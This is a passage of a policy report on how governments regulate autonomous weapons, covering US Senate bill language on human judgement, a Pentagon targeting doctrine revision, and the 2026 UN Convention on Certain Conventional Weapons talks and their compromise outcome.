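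Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary in a letter that a quick revision might shorten testing or reduce commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The Senate Armed Services Committee has put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft defence bill for 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill would also make some of the directive's testing rules law, but does not define what the judgement would involve.

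American targeting doctrine already anticipates a smaller role for the operator. A revision approved in April 2026 covers future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The document describes current practice as a human in the loop and says that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because the doctrine's chapter is about the future, but designers would plan for a very different operator depending on which one they followed.

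### The United Nations talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, its expert group agreed on elements for a possible instrument. Presenting them at a preparatory meeting, the group's chair said they include a requirement for control and human judgement, a description of how people exercise them, and a call for users to be able to understand a weapon's expected effects (the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript).

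The requirement leaves much open. CCW GGE on LAWS (2025), a draft from the previous December, referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Commenting on a draft from August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) singled out measures that gave practical guidance on human judgement, and a requirement that a weapon's operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Austria said at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had then forced late changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed. The earlier drafts are therefore an unreliable guide to what the group finally agreed.

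Governments also read the agreed text differently. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said the text does not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. Austria insists that humans must always remain in control. A battery that fires when its operator does not respond could satisfy the Turkish and Russian positions but not the Austrian one.

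The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. Governments gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*).

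The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. Such a treaty would probably restrict the coastal battery rather than ban it, and governments would still have to decide whether a commander who set a corridor an hour earlier has enough control over the shot.
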